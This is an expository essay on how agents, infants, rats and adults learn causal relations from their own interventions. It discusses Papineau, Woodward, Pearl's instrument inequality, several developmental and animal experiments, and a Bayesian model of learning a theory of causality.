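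Actions have no special role in this theory. Papineau argues that they aren't generally interventions, because background factors often influence both a choice and its result, as household wealth does in his school example. He uses "intervention" for any way of producing a factor that makes the factor independent of the result's other causes without disrupting anything else.

Papineau thinks this lets us remove the circularity in Woodward's account. Woodward needs the notion of "other causes" to define an intervention. If another theory can identify those causes without mentioning interventions, we can use it to define an intervention, and causes will still be correlated with their effects under interventions. Papineau makes this point about probabilistic theories, but it applies equally to his own theory.

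He leaves two difficulties largely open. The first is that such a system of laws may not lie behind every case of causation. He finds some encouragement in thermodynamics, where standard explanations also combine deterministic equations with independent microscopic starting conditions. The second is that some contrived systems have independent inputs but an order that doesn't match the real direction of causation. He hopes to exclude these, for example because they aren't genuinely lawlike or don't fit into larger systems.

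Elliott and Lange argue that any connection between statistical independence and causal direction is contingent at best. They are criticizing Woodward's *Flagpoles anyone?* (2022), but the objection also bears on Papineau. If independent inputs only happen to accompany causes in our world, they may be a good guide to causal direction without constituting it.

### Do correlations always need causal assumptions?

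According to Papineau, Woodward tends to insist that correlations reveal causal order only given further causal assumptions. Papineau replies that when a set of correlations leaves the order open, further possible correlations would settle it. For example, if X and Y are correlated, finding something correlated with Y but not with X would show that Y doesn't cause X. He accepts that such a variable may not always exist.

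His reply also assumes that the variables include all their common causes. Papineau notes that a defender of the probabilistic theory can answer this by identifying the true causal order with the one that would remain as more and more variables were added. That may be enough to define causation, but an agent always has a limited list of variables and can't observe the outside inputs to check whether they are independent.

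A Y-structure partly avoids this problem, because the agent can start without knowing any particular cause and doesn't have to assume that it has recorded all the common causes. The agent still has to assume the Markov and faithfulness conditions. According to Baumgartner, every available method that lacks prior causal knowledge needs causal assumptions, including assumptions about how data reflect causal structures. Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" therefore still applies, but the input can be a general principle about causes. Woodward's 2022 paper discusses ways to infer causal direction from observational data using assumptions of independence and invariance, so he and Papineau may disagree less about method than about how to interpret such assumptions.

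### Comparing habit with a coin

An agent that can randomise can test this more directly by comparing the results of its habitual choices with the results when a coin decides. It should collect both sets of results over the same period, because otherwise a change in the weather or its health could explain the difference.

Recording inclinations avoids this problem. Bareinboim and colleagues use an agent's intended actions to find better choices, but the same record can show whether its habits are exogenous. Suppose the earlier agent, whose joints ache when pressure falls, notes each morning whether it feels like pushing the barometer's dial down, then tosses a coin to decide whether to push it down or hold it up. Whichever way the coin lands, storms follow on 54% of the mornings when it feels like pushing and on 17% of the others. The agent can tell from this that its inclinations vary with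 something that affects storms, even if it never learns about the pressure or notices the ache.

With two actions, this test detects exactly the fault that would make the habitual record misleading. When a coin chooses the action, the rate at which y follows a is an average of two rates, one for times when the agent was inclined towards a and one for times when it wasn't. The habitual record contains only the first, so it is correct for a exactly when the two rates are equal. An agent that passes the test could use years of earlier choices as evidence, provided that the influences on its choices haven't changed.

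The test makes the causal assumption that the coin is independent of the other causes of the result. It also assumes that tossing the coin doesn't change what the agent feels inclined to do. So the agent can use a coin to check whether its habitual actions are exogenous, but it needs some other reason to accept these assumptions.

### Inequalities that a valid instrument must satisfy

Sometimes a coin flip influences an agent's action without fully determining it. The coin is an instrument if it is also independent of the result's other causes and affects the result only through the action. *On falsification of the binary instrumental variable model* (2016) points out that data on an action and its result alone can't refute the assumption that the two have no hidden common cause, because that assumption places no constraint on the data. Adding an instrument with a limited number of values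 creates constraints that data can violate.

Pearl (2013), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, derived an inequality of this kind. Suppose a coin tells a poor sleeper to take a tablet on heads and not on tails, but the sleeper sometimes ignores it. If the coin is a valid instrument, then

P(no tablet, sleeps badly | tails) + P(no tablet, sleeps well | heads) ≤ 1

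If the coin affects sleep only through the tablet, then any given night without a tablet must turn out the same after heads as after tails, all else being equal. So no night can belong both to the group that would go badly without a tablet after tails and to the group that would go well without one after heads. The shares of nights in these two groups therefore can't add up to more than 1.

Suppose the sleeper never takes a tablet after tails and sleeps well on half of those nights. After heads, the sleeper takes a tablet on 10% of nights and sleeps well on 80% of the others. The sum is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.22, so the coin can't be a valid instrument. Either it affects sleep without the tablet, perhaps by making the sleeper hopeful, or it is correlated with other causes of sleep. Pearl notes that careful randomisation would rule out the second explanation, while an effective placebo that excluded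 direct effects would rule out the first. So one needs a causal assumption about one condition to conclude that the other has failed.

The coin can also pass the test without being a valid instrument. If the sleeper took a tablet on half of the nights after heads, and still slept well on 80% of the rest, the sum would be only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The sleeper might have taken tablets on the worst nights, so the figures no longer prove that anything is wrong. If the sleeper always followed the coin, there would be no nights without a tablet after heads, and the coin would pass however strong the placebo effect was. Pearl therefore says that the test can screen out very bad instruments but won't always detect a faulty one.

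The test also fails when the action can vary continuously, such as when the sleeper can take any dose. Pearl conjectured that a valid instrument could then produce any data, and *Non-testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (2018) proves that no test is possible in the most general case. The inequality depends on nights when the sleeper would take the same dose whether the coin lands heads or tails. If the dose can vary continuously, the coin might change it at least slightly every night, so there may be no such nights.

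### Learning what an unknown intervention changed

Some algorithms learn from interventions without being told which variables the interventions acted on. They compare data from different periods and look for the causal rules that have changed.

Suppose an agent has records of pressure, a barometer's dial and storms for two periods. In the second period, somebody secretly set the dial at random, so that it read low on half the days. Low pressure is equally common in both periods, and storms at any given pressure are as common in the second period as in the first. Only the relation between pressure and the dial has changed, which suggests that the tampering acted on the dial.

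The comparison can also show which way an arrow points. If the agent drew the arrow from dial to pressure, two things would have changed between the periods. The dial would be down on 50% of days instead of 34%, and pressure would be low on 30% of the days with a fallen dial instead of 79%. An algorithm that prefers the graph with the fewest changes would choose the arrow from pressure to dial. The intervention doesn't have to control the dial completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines on what one can learn from "soft" interventions, such as the cash payments to parolees.

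This approach assumes that interventions change only a few rules, and usually that nothing in the system influences when they happen. Both assumptions are causal, and the second is the one an agent would want to check about its own actions. Suppose the agent with aching joints treats the days when it chose to push the dial down as one period and the other days as another. Pressure is low on 63% of the days with a push and 10% of the days without one. An algorithm that assumed the pushes came from outside the system would infer that they lowered the pressure. The agent could reject this if it had measured the pressure before each push, since a push can't change an earlier reading. It would then also have evidence that the pressure had influenced its choice. If it had recorded only its pushes and the storms, the algorithm would infer that the pushes caused the storms.

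## How do infants, animals and adults learn from what they do?

Babies, rats and most adults learn from acting without randomising their actions or analysing correlations. Woodward suggests that people, and perhaps some animals, use a shortcut. They tend to treat their voluntary actions as interventions, and to assume that those actions caused whatever changes soon afterwards. "Voluntary" has its everyday sense here, in which pouring milk into coffee is voluntary but accidentally spilling it isn't. Learners can use the shortcut without having a concept of an intervention. It works if they can usually tell which of their movements were voluntary, and if voluntary actions are usually exogenous.

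A learner that uses this shortcut *relies* on exogeneity, because it will go wrong when its actions share causes with their results. A learner that *represented* exogeneity would also draw different conclusions depending on what had prompted an action. For example, if it pushed a barometer's dial to see whether that changed the weather, it would trust the result less if aching joints had prompted the push than if a coin flip had, because the weather may also affect its joints. Psychologists have mostly tested whether a learner distinguishes what it did from what it only saw, which is a weaker requirement.

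### Three kinds of learner

The primatologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call imagined an ape that, for the first time, sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. They thought most primatologists would be astounded if the ape then shook the branch itself. Woodward uses their example to distinguish three kinds of learner.

| Learner | Which relations it grasps | How it could learn to shake the branch |
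|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | Between its own acts and their results | By shaking the branch and seeing fruit fall |
| Agent-causal | Also between other agents' acts and their results | Also by watching another ape shake it |
| Fully causal | Also between events that no agent produced | Also by watching the wind shake it |

An egocentric learner may know that a certain arm movement brings fruit without thinking of the branch's movement as a separate step. A fully causal learner understands that its arms move the branch and that the moving branch drops the fruit, so it can look for other ways to move the branch, such as pulling on a vine. Woodward thinks imitation often requires separating the steps in this way, because a young animal may be too small or weak to copy an adult's movements exactly and must find its own way to produce the intermediate step.

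A fully causal learner can learn from more events but is more exposed to confounding. When wind shakes a branch and fruit falls, the wind might have knocked the fruit down directly, in which case shaking the branch would achieve nothing. An egocentric learner avoids this mistake because it learns only from its own actions, which are more often exogenous than the weather.

### What one's own acts achieve

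In a well-known experiment, a researcher ties a string from a baby's leg to a mobile above the cot, so that the mobile moves when the baby kicks. Babies a few months old soon kick more often. Woodward gives this as an example of ordinary movements that meet the conditions for an intervention, since whatever makes the baby kick is unlikely to move the mobile in some other way. The baby doesn't need to know this. But if draughts both startled the baby into kicking and stirred the mobile, the baby might learn to kick even though kicking had no effect on the mobile. Extra kicking doesn't show that the baby understands what the string does, since an egocentric learner could behave in the same way.

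Rats that press a lever for food are a little more discriminating. According to Woodward, both their rate of pressing and people's judgements of how strongly an action causes an outcome depend on the difference

Δp = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If food arrives just as often without a press as with one, Δp is zero, and rats tend to press less. Both rats and people are also less likely to connect an action with a delayed outcome.

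But Δp can't show whether the actions were exogenous. It is 0.37 for the earlier agent with aching joints, even though pushing the dial has no effect on storms. A learner that tracked only Δp would therefore rely on its actions being exogenous without representing that they are.

Rats keep pressing even when food comes as often without a press as with one, provided that a brief light precedes each delivery they didn't earn. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine's explanation is that the light marks another possible cause of the unearned food, so the rat discounts that food when judging what its presses achieve. This correction resembles Papineau's advice to compare results while holding their other causes fixed, but it only helps with causes the rat can perceive.

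Apes learn from their own actions too, but often without seeming to grasp why those actions work. When Wolfgang Köhler gave apes boxes to stack so that they could reach food, they built unstable towers and sometimes pulled out a box that was supporting another. In a later study by Elisabetta Visalberghi and Loredana Trinca, monkeys and apes had to push food out of a transparent tube. They could take apart a bundle of sticks that was too thick to fit, but they also tried sticks that were too short and pieces of limp tape.

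Woodward considers two compatible explanations. Apes may know weight mainly as the effort of lifting something, and so fail to see that it matters when one box rests on another. They may also be closer to egocentric learners, who don't think of one object as acting on another without the learner's involvement.

### From one's own acts to other people's

An agent-causal learner connects its own actions with those of others. Developmental psychologists have studied this connection by asking whether babies who can do something are better at understanding someone else doing it.

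In one task, a baby can pull a cloth to get the toy resting on it. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) describe a finding that 10-month-olds who did this more systematically were also better at identifying the goal of another person who did it. (This Woodward is the psychologist Amanda Woodward, not the philosopher.) *Shifting goals*, a later paper on the same subject, adds that less skilled babies paid more attention to the relation between the person and the cloth than to that between the person and the toy.

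These correlations don't show that doing leads to understanding, because babies who are more mature in general might be better at both. To test whether experience makes a difference, researchers have to give it to some babies and not to others.

In *Experience matters*, Sommerville, Hildebrand and Crane (2008) compared babies with different experience of a cane, which 10-month-olds rarely use as a tool without help. They divided 51 babies into three groups, according to the University of Washington's *Psychologists show experience may be the best teacher for infants* (2008). One group learned to pull in a toy with the crook of a cane, another watched an adult imitate a baby who was learning to do this, and the third had no experience with the cane before the test.

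Every baby then watched a researcher use one of two canes to get one of two toys. The researcher switched the toys while the baby couldn't see, and then used either the same cane to get a new toy or a new cane to get the same toy. Babies tend to look longer at a change that matters to them, so a baby who thought the researcher's goal was the toy should look longer when the toy was new. The trained babies did, but the babies who had only watched looked equally long at both changes, as did those with no experience. Within the trained group, those who were best at getting the toy looked longest at the new-toy trials.

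The comparison between groups is better evidence than the correlation within the trained group, where general maturity could again explain both abilities. But pulling the cane also gave the babies practice, the feel of the movement and a reason to pay attention, so the experiment doesn't show that acting helped *because* their actions were exogenous. Jessica Sommerville suggested that babies learn to anticipate an action's results in order to become skilled at it, and then use the same anticipation when they watch others.

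Chung and Filippi (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, trained 80 nine-month-olds with a cane and tested whether they understood another person's goal. The babies saw an experimenter go for one of two toys and could then choose a toy themselves. Choosing the experimenter's toy suggests that they had recognised it as the goal. The researchers randomly assigned half of the babies to take this test before the training and half to take it afterwards. Training improved the babies' understanding, especially if their parents had reported weaker skills at multi-step problems. Babies tested before training drew on the skills they already had. Random assignment makes it unlikely that general maturity explains the benefit of training. However, no group only watched someone use the cane, so the study doesn't test whether doing is better than watching.

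Babies can also learn about tools from watching. *Observational Learning and Generalization in Infant Grasps of Novel Tools* found that babies at first preferred to hold an unfamiliar tool by its narrow end, but seeing an adult use it influenced where they held it afterwards. They were more likely to apply this to a tool that differed only in colour than to one that also differed in shape. But learning how to hold a tool may be easier than learning what it does. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?* describes earlier experiments that failed to show babies learning to use a tool by watching. It suggests that a few demonstrations in one session may not be enough, since babies at home watch adults use spoons for months.

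Gijsbers and de Bruin's reconstruction, in which causal thinking begins with one's own actions, fits the cane experiments fairly well. It fits less well with Liu (2019), which reports five experiments with 152 three-month-olds, who were too young to reach for objects. The babies watched a person reach for an object either directly or by a needlessly long path. When the person's touch changed the state of the object, the babies looked longer at the inefficient reach. This difference disappeared when there was a short gap in space and time between the action and the change. Adults' causal judgements are also sensitive to such gaps, so babies may see other people's actions as causes before they can perform those actions themselves. But these babies had been kicking and grasping at things for three months, so the result doesn't rule out a role for simpler experiences of acting.

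### Events that nobody produced

Psychologists often test whether someone has learned a causal relation, and not just a correlation, by checking whether they can use it to design a new action. Waismeyer (2015) calls this a "gold-standard" test.

In *Just do it?*, Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues (2009) gave young children a version of Tomasello and Call's problem. A block slid along a stage, apparently by itself, until it touched a base. A toy plane connected to the base by an orange wire then lit up and spun. After the children had seen this four times, the block touched the base again but the plane did nothing. Sixteen of 18 toddlers (average age two) and 16 of 18 preschoolers (average age nearly four) looked towards the plane as if they expected it to start. Both groups had therefore learned that the block touching the base predicted the plane starting.

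The experimenter then gave each child the block and asked, "Can you make the toy go?" If a child hadn't moved the block to the base after a minute, the experimenter moved it most of the way and handed it back. Bonawitz and her colleagues recorded whether the children moved the block without this prompt, and whether they looked at the plane after moving it, prompted or not.

| What the children saw or heard | Moved the block unprompted | Expected the plane to start |
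|---|---|---|
| Preschoolers: block moves by itself | 10 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Toddlers: block moves by itself | 0 of 16 | 0 of 14 |
| Toddlers: same, but the plane always starts | 1 of 15 | 1 of 14 |
| Toddlers: a person moves the block | 12 of 18 | 13 of 16 |
| Toddlers: block moves by itself, then a person moves it once | 8 of 18 | 9 of 16 |
| Toddlers: plane attached directly to the base | 10 of 18 | 11 of 16 |
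| Toddlers: "The block can make it go", then "Can you make it go?" | 12 of 18 | 8 of 16 |
| Toddlers: "The block can make it go", then "Can you turn on the toy?" | 9 of 18 | 10 of 16 |
| Toddlers: "See the block? Here it goes!" | 6 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The toddlers in the second row played with the block, and when the experimenter later showed them how it could start the plane, they did this again and again, so they were interested in the block and able to move it. They seemed to treat a connection between two events as something they could use only if a person was involved, the objects were in direct contact or an adult described the events in causal terms. Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise found that toddlers easily learn that one event predicts another, but try to produce the second by causing the first only in a few contexts. Comparisons between rows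 need some caution, because most of them come from separate experiments and the researchers didn't randomly assign children across them.

The toddlers' reluctance was not exactly a mistake, because the block had no effect on the plane. A person hidden behind the stage was sliding the block with a lever and starting the plane with a button, and so was a common cause of both events, like the air pressure in the barometer example. The preschoolers, like adults who saw the display, took the block to be the cause. But trying the block was still the best way to find out whether it was. Bonawitz and her colleagues point out that a child can test a prediction by acting without being sure that it reflects a cause.

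The fifth row of the table makes it doubtful that the toddlers learned more from seeing a person move the block because a person's action is more likely to be exogenous. In that condition, the person moved the block only once, and the plane did *not* start. A learner that gave special weight to interventions should have become less confident that the block worked. Instead, 9 of 16 toddlers expected it to work for them, compared with none of those who had only seen it move by itself. The researchers suggest that the person's action led the toddlers to see starting the plane as a goal. If so, the toddlers were responding to what the person seemed to want, rather than to whether the person's movement was independent of the plane's other causes.

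Older children can make better use of other people's interventions. Woodward describes experiments in which children see two interlocking gears, A and B, turn together when someone flips a switch. The experimenter turns the switch off, removes one gear and turns the switch on again. If A turns without B, but B doesn't turn without A, A must be driving B. Young children draw this conclusion without turning either gear themselves. This nearly applies Woodward's definition of a direct cause, because removing a gear holds it fixed while the switch is changed. The children can assume that the experimenter's choices don't depend on the mechanism, so the task doesn't show what they would conclude if a gear tended to come off when the other was about to stop.

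### Rats that sound the tone themselves

Animals apply some of what they learn by watching to their own actions. Bonawitz and her colleagues accept this, but in 2009 they knew of no study in which an animal had invented a suitable new action after only observing that one event predicted another. One study suggested that dogs do not invent actions in this way.

In *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) tested whether rats that had only watched a pattern of events could predict what would happen when they intervened in it. Their first experiment has the same structure as the barometer example.

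| Barometer | Rat experiment |
|---|---|
| Low pressure | A light |
| Fallen dial | A tone |
| Storm | Sugar solution |
| Agent's hand | A lever that sounds the tone |

For six days, the light was followed by the tone on some trials and by sugar solution on others. A rat that took the light to be a common cause of the tone and the sugar should look for sugar when it hears the tone, because the tone is a sign that the light has occurred. But if the rat sounded the tone itself by pressing a lever, the tone would no longer be a sign of the light, just as a dial is no longer a sign of low pressure when someone pushes it down. The rat should then be less inclined to look for sugar.

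The researchers also trained the rats with a noise that always came at the same time as the sugar. If a rat took the noise to be a cause of sugar, it should look for sugar after the noise whether or not it had produced the noise itself.

*Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* reports that the first experiment began with 32 rats. The researchers analysed 23, after excluding five for poor learning and losing data from four through equipment failure. During the test, each press of the lever sounded the tone or the noise for the rat that pressed it and for a partner in another chamber. As predicted, rats put their noses into the feeder less often after a tone they had produced than after one that came unprompted. With the noise, whether they had produced it made no clear difference. The evidence for this contrast between the tone and the noise was borderline, since a contrast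 at least this large would occur 5% of the time if there were no real difference.

A second experiment compared the common-cause training with a chain, in which the tone came before the light and the light came before the sugar, so producing the tone should lead to sugar. In the period when the chain-trained rats should have expected sugar, they searched no more or less if they had produced the tone themselves. The rats with common-cause training again searched less after tones they had produced. However, they didn't search significantly less than the chain-trained rats that had produced the tone. This fits the theory poorly, because only the chain-trained rats had reason to expect sugar.

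Blaisdell and his colleagues concluded that current theories of association couldn't explain the rats' behaviour. Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, offer a simpler explanation. A rat that has just pressed the lever may still be busy with it when the tone begins, and so have less time to visit the feeder. When Dwyer and other colleagues repeated the procedure in 2009, rats visited the feeder less in the conditions where they pressed the lever more during the sound. Dwyer's group didn't find the crucial difference between common-cause training and the other kinds, though Blaisdell's group had reported a successful replication in 2008.

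Blaisdell and his colleagues pointed out that competition between the lever and the feeder can't easily explain why producing the noise made no difference in the original experiment, since those rats had to press the lever too. They added that rats with and without control of the tone had pressed the lever about equally often over the whole session. But they hadn't recorded in every condition whether the presses came during the tone, and a programming error had erased all the lever data from the second experiment. Dwyer and Burgess appealed to Morgan's Canon, a principle in animal psychology that one shouldn't explain behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough. They didn't claim to have shown that rats can't reason about causes.

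### What rats do before they press

Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, recorded what rats did throughout the test, not only after the tone began. They gave 20 rats the common-cause training. Ten could then sound the tone with a lever. Each of the other ten was paired with one of these rats and heard the tone whenever that rat sounded it.

As in the original experiment, rats that controlled the tone spent less time at the feeder while it sounded than their partners did. But they spent more time there than their partners in the ten seconds before the tone, which neither of the earlier explanations predicts. Bowers and Timberlake think that a hungry rat tends to search a place where it has found food, then grab a small object like the lever as if it were prey. A tone that starts when the rat presses the lever therefore sounds at the point in this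 sequence when the rat has just left the feeder.

The partners' levers did nothing, but these rats sometimes touched them too. Their visits to the feeder also rose shortly before a touch and fell just afterwards. The drop therefore occurs even when the rat hasn't produced a tone that it might discount.

This is strong evidence against reading the original effect as a sign of causal reasoning, but it doesn't fully explain the 2006 results, because Bowers and Timberlake included no group trained with the noise or the chain. They also note a problem with the causal interpretation, which is that the rats could tell during the test that the light hadn't come on. Similarly, someone who can see that the pressure is high has no reason to expect a storm when a barometer's dial falls, whoever moved it. The tone would be useful evidence of food only if the rats supposed that some other, unseen cause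 produced both.

Even if the causal interpretation were correct, it would show only that rats treat their own presses as coming from outside the usual pattern of events. The experimenters had ensured that the light never prompted a press. Testing whether rats represent exogeneity would require comparing these presses with presses that the light did prompt. A rat that understood the difference should still expect food after the prompted presses.

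### Acting rats and their passive partners

In the 2006 experiment, rats first learned by observation and then had the chance to act. In *Intervening to Learn About Effects of One's Actions* (2018), Bowers and Timberlake instead asked whether rats learn more about a signal if they can produce it themselves.

In one experiment, ten rats worked in pairs for 15 days. Eight times a day, both rats heard a tone and then received food. One rat in each pair could also sound the tone in both chambers by touching a lever, but no food followed. The two rats therefore heard the same tones and received food at the same times, but only the rat that controlled the lever could tell which tones it had produced.

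Suppose the acting rat sounds the tone eight times in a day. Its partner finds that food follows half of all tones. The acting rat can predict food much better, because food follows every tone it didn't produce and none that it did. It could also conclude that the tone doesn't cause the food. So one might expect the two rats to respond differently to the tones that came before food.

The two groups' visits to the feeder did not clearly differ, although both groups learned to visit it when they heard the tone. The same was true in two smaller experiments. In one, eight rats each controlled one signal while their partners controlled another, and producing a signal brought no food. In the other, six of these rats could produce a new signal that did bring food. Bowers and Timberlake calculated that their feeder data favoured "no important difference" over the alternative by about 7 to 1, 22 to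 1 and 8 to 1 in the three experiments. These figures depend on how large a difference counts as important, and the samples were small.

The acting and passive rats in the 15-day experiment did differ in where they spent their time. The passive rats stayed near the feeder, while the acting rats spent more time at the far end of the chamber, particularly in the early days. Perhaps the acting rats had a better idea of when food would come and felt free to wander. Bowers and Timberlake prefer to explain the difference by how rats search for food. Either way, control of the tone affected the rats' behaviour, but not as one would expect if they were using their presses as experiments on what causes food.

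### Adults: seeing and doing

The evidence that people distinguish seeing from doing is much clearer for adults. Woodward describes a study by Steven Sloman and David Lagnado in which people learned that A causes B and B causes C. Some then heard that B had not happened, while others heard that someone had intervened to prevent B. The second group thought it more likely that A had happened. They were right, because the absence of B is evidence against A only if nobody interfered with B.

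In another study by Sloman and Lagnado, people imagined one billiard ball hitting a second, which hit a third. Almost everyone said that if the second ball had been unable to move, the first would still have moved but the third would not. People answered less consistently when the balls were replaced with abstract statements of the form "if p then q, and if q then r". Many then inferred from the absence of q that p was absent too. So people seem to reason differently about interventions when they think a relation is causal.

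These participants represented an intervention as cutting a variable off from its usual causes. None of the rat experiments shows that rats do this. But the researchers told the participants that someone had intervened, so they didn't have to work out whether the action was exogenous.

York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman came closer to this question in 2009 by studying how people think about their own choices. They told participants about actions that were correlated with a benefit, and varied whether the action caused the benefit or a common cause produced both. People were more willing to choose the action when it caused the benefit. In Cheryl's position, they would see no point in avoiding bananas to prevent a migraine. They treated a choice as independent of the common cause, as Ramsey thought a deciding agent should.

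Adults also tend to learn causal relations faster and more reliably when they can intervene than when they only watch, and some choose their interventions well. Woodward cites an experiment by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which one of the possible structures was a chain from X to Y to Z. Many people chose to intervene on Y, which is more informative than intervening on either end. If the chain is the actual structure, changing Y will affect Z but not X.

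Exogeneity can't be the whole reason acting helps. David Sobel and Tamar Kushnir reported in 2003 that people who followed instructions learned less than people who decided for themselves what to do. Yet an action someone else chooses is usually at least as independent of the system as one the learner chooses. People who make their own choices may learn more because they can test whatever they are unsure about, or because they pay closer attention. Woodward notes that psychologists still disagree about the explanation.

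### When the sense of agency is wrong

Woodward once put his key into his car door just as the alarm went off in the next car, and had a strong impression that he had set it off. Bonawitz and her colleagues mention a researcher who, as a child, dropped a vase just before a citywide power cut and worried that she had caused it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner has collected many such illusions of agency.

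We would expect errors like these from people who tend to assume that they caused whatever happens just after they act. Bonawitz and her colleagues defend this assumption as reasonable, because when events consistently follow an action, the action is more likely to have caused them than to have coincided with some other cause each time. Woodward also cites a report by David and Ann Premack that people feel less responsible for events that follow their involuntary movements, though he says that this needs more systematic study. Feeling less responsible would make sense if involuntary movements are less likely to be interventions.

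Repetition usually corrects errors that come from coincidence. If an unrelated alarm has a 1% chance of going off just after Woodward turns his key, the chance of this happening twice in a row is 1 in 10,000. The alarm would probably stay silent when he tried again, and after a few more tries he would have little reason to think his key was responsible.

Repetition doesn't correct errors that come from confounding, as with the villagers who felt like dancing when clouds gathered. The sense of agency can be accurate in such cases. Woodward gives the example of a doctor in a badly designed trial who chooses which patients get a drug, where their health unconsciously influences the choice. The doctor does make each decision, and could feel fully in control while being wrong about the drug's effect.

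## How much causal knowledge has to be built in?

A baby, a rat or a simple program that learns from its own actions relies on the assumption that those actions are exogenous. The learner either starts with this assumption or acquires it from experience. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how much causal knowledge a mind must have before experience can teach it more.

### From Kant to infant psychology

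Hume held that people learn about causes only by finding that one kind of event regularly follows another. Kant thought this left out part of the concept. Calling A the cause of B means that B *must* follow A, by a rule without exceptions, but experience shows only that B usually has followed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008) explains that Kant therefore gave the concept an "a priori" origin, meaning that the understanding supplies it rather than deriving it from experience.

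In Kant's example, someone notices that a body grows warm whenever the sun has shone on it for long enough. So far they have only perceived a regularity. They judge that the sun *causes* the warmth when they treat the regularity as a necessary rule that holds for everyone. The understanding adds the form "if this, then necessarily that" to the sunshine and warmth given in experience.

An agent looking for means to an end only needs to know which actions make a result more likely, not which ones necessitate it. But it still has to treat some events, such as its own pushes on a dial, as better evidence of what causes what than others. This leaves a weaker version of Kant's question, which is how a learner comes to treat those events differently.

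Some psychologists think infants are born with some causal knowledge. *The perception of causality in infancy* (Saxe and Carey, 2006) describes Albert Michotte's proposal that people have an innate mechanism for perceiving causation in collisions, and that all their other causal ideas come from it. Alan Leslie proposed specialised mental modules, including one that represents certain objects as agents. *Knowing who dunnit* (Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey, 2007) reports that babies of seven and ten months used a beanbag's motion to infer the position of a hand but not of a toy block, as if they expected an agent to have set the beanbag moving. More recently, *Infants’ inferences about insides reveal parallel causal representations*, by Carey and her colleagues, proposes that infants have several independent ways of representing causes, which they must combine later.

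Others think that general learning abilities could be enough. But Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2010) point out that people often learn little from correlations alone, even from a lot of data, unless they already have strong background knowledge. So anyone who thinks causal understanding is learned has to explain where that background knowledge comes from. *Reconstructing constructivism* (Gopnik and Wellman, 2012) suggests that children learn the more abstract framework as well as particular causes.

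### Learning what an intervention is

Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, worked out how this could happen. Their model has three layers:

1. a theory, which is a set of general laws that apply to every causal system,
2. a causal graph for each system, and
3. the events that occur in each system on each trial.

The learner sees only the events. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities given new evidence, to judge theories and graphs at the same time.

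Each system has four variables. The barometer example would be one such system, with the variables hand, pressure, dial and storm. A theory combines up to five of eleven candidate laws, including these six:

| Candidate law | In the correct theory? |
|---|---|
| Nothing causes an A-variable | Yes |
| An A-variable directly affects at most one other variable | Yes |
| Anything with feature 1 is an A-variable | Yes |
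| Anything with feature 2 is an A-variable | No |
| Every two variables have a direct link | No |
| Nothing causes anything | No |

At the start, "A" has no meaning. If the learner adopts the first two laws, "A" comes to mean roughly "intervention". The first law resembles exogeneity, and the second resembles the no-side-route condition. The two features are things a learner might perceive about an event. One might be a feeling of having brought it about, which would help identify interventions. The other might be that it happened in the morning, which would not help.

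The learner began by treating all 691 possible theories as equally probable. Goodman and his co-authors gave it data from 50 systems that obeyed the correct theory, each with one intervention variable. In most runs it found the correct theory with fewer than 30 observations per system, before it had worked out most of the individual graphs. After about 60 observations per system, it identified graphs as well as a learner that had started with the correct theory.

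It may seem odd that the general theory comes first. To see how this is possible, suppose that in each system the observations fit "nothing causes the variable with feature 1" only 1.2 times as well as "something causes it". A learner that began with even odds would be just 55% confident about any one system. But if one of these statements must be true of all 50 systems, the ratios multiply:

1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100

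The learner can then be almost certain of the general law, and can rule out arrows into that variable in every system, while still unsure about most of the other arrows. Goodman and colleagues call this effect "the blessing of abstraction". It depends on seeing many different systems. When they divided the same number of observations among only five systems, the learner made very slow progress, but with 500 systems it did well after seeing each one only a few times.

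This offers a way around Baumgartner's regress of identification, because the Bayesian learner does not have to verify any intervention first. It compares combinations of laws, a classification of events and a set of graphs by how well each combination predicts what it sees. It can therefore learn even if "cause" and "intervention" depend on each other. Baumgartner could still ask what justifies the assumptions the learner starts with.

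### What a detector adds, and what stays innate

When neither feature helped to identify interventions, the learner discovered the first two laws extremely slowly. When one feature picked out half of the interventions, or two features picked out a quarter each, it learned almost as fast as when one feature picked out all of them. So a few crude detectors are enough. As candidates, Goodman and colleagues suggest a feeling of one's own efficacy, a sense of where one's limbs are and an ability to recognise other agents.

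"Learning a Theory of Causality" argues for "minimal nativism", which combines powerful general learning with weak special-purpose detectors. On this view, the mechanisms that Michotte and Leslie described only have to draw attention to events from which a learner could acquire the concept of a cause, without containing that concept themselves. The early appearance of causal knowledge is also weaker evidence of innateness than it seems, since a child could learn the general principles of causality before most particular causes.

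The model still starts with a lot:

- a logical language for stating laws, with a spare term, "A", to which the learner can give a meaning,
- a relation of dependence that has a direction, can't run in circles and determines how probable events are,
- the ability to compare theories by Bayes' rule,
- a world already divided into separate systems and variables, and
- the detectors.

The second item is close to what Kant thought the understanding must supply, though with probabilities in place of necessity. The learner starts out assuming that some things depend on others, then discovers which things do and which events are useful for finding out.

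The learner's world is also easier than an ordinary agent's in two ways. First, the model has no hidden common causes, so Cheryl's potassium deficiency would have to be one of the variables the learner could see. Second, the detectors in these simulations miss some interventions but don't flag other events as interventions. The law that anything with feature 1 is an A-variable allows no exceptions, so it would be false if Cheryl had the same feeling of acting when her deficiency made her reach for a banana. The simulations therefore show how a learner could come to treat its actions as interventions in general, but not how it could learn to make exceptions.

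### Acting without the idea of an intervention

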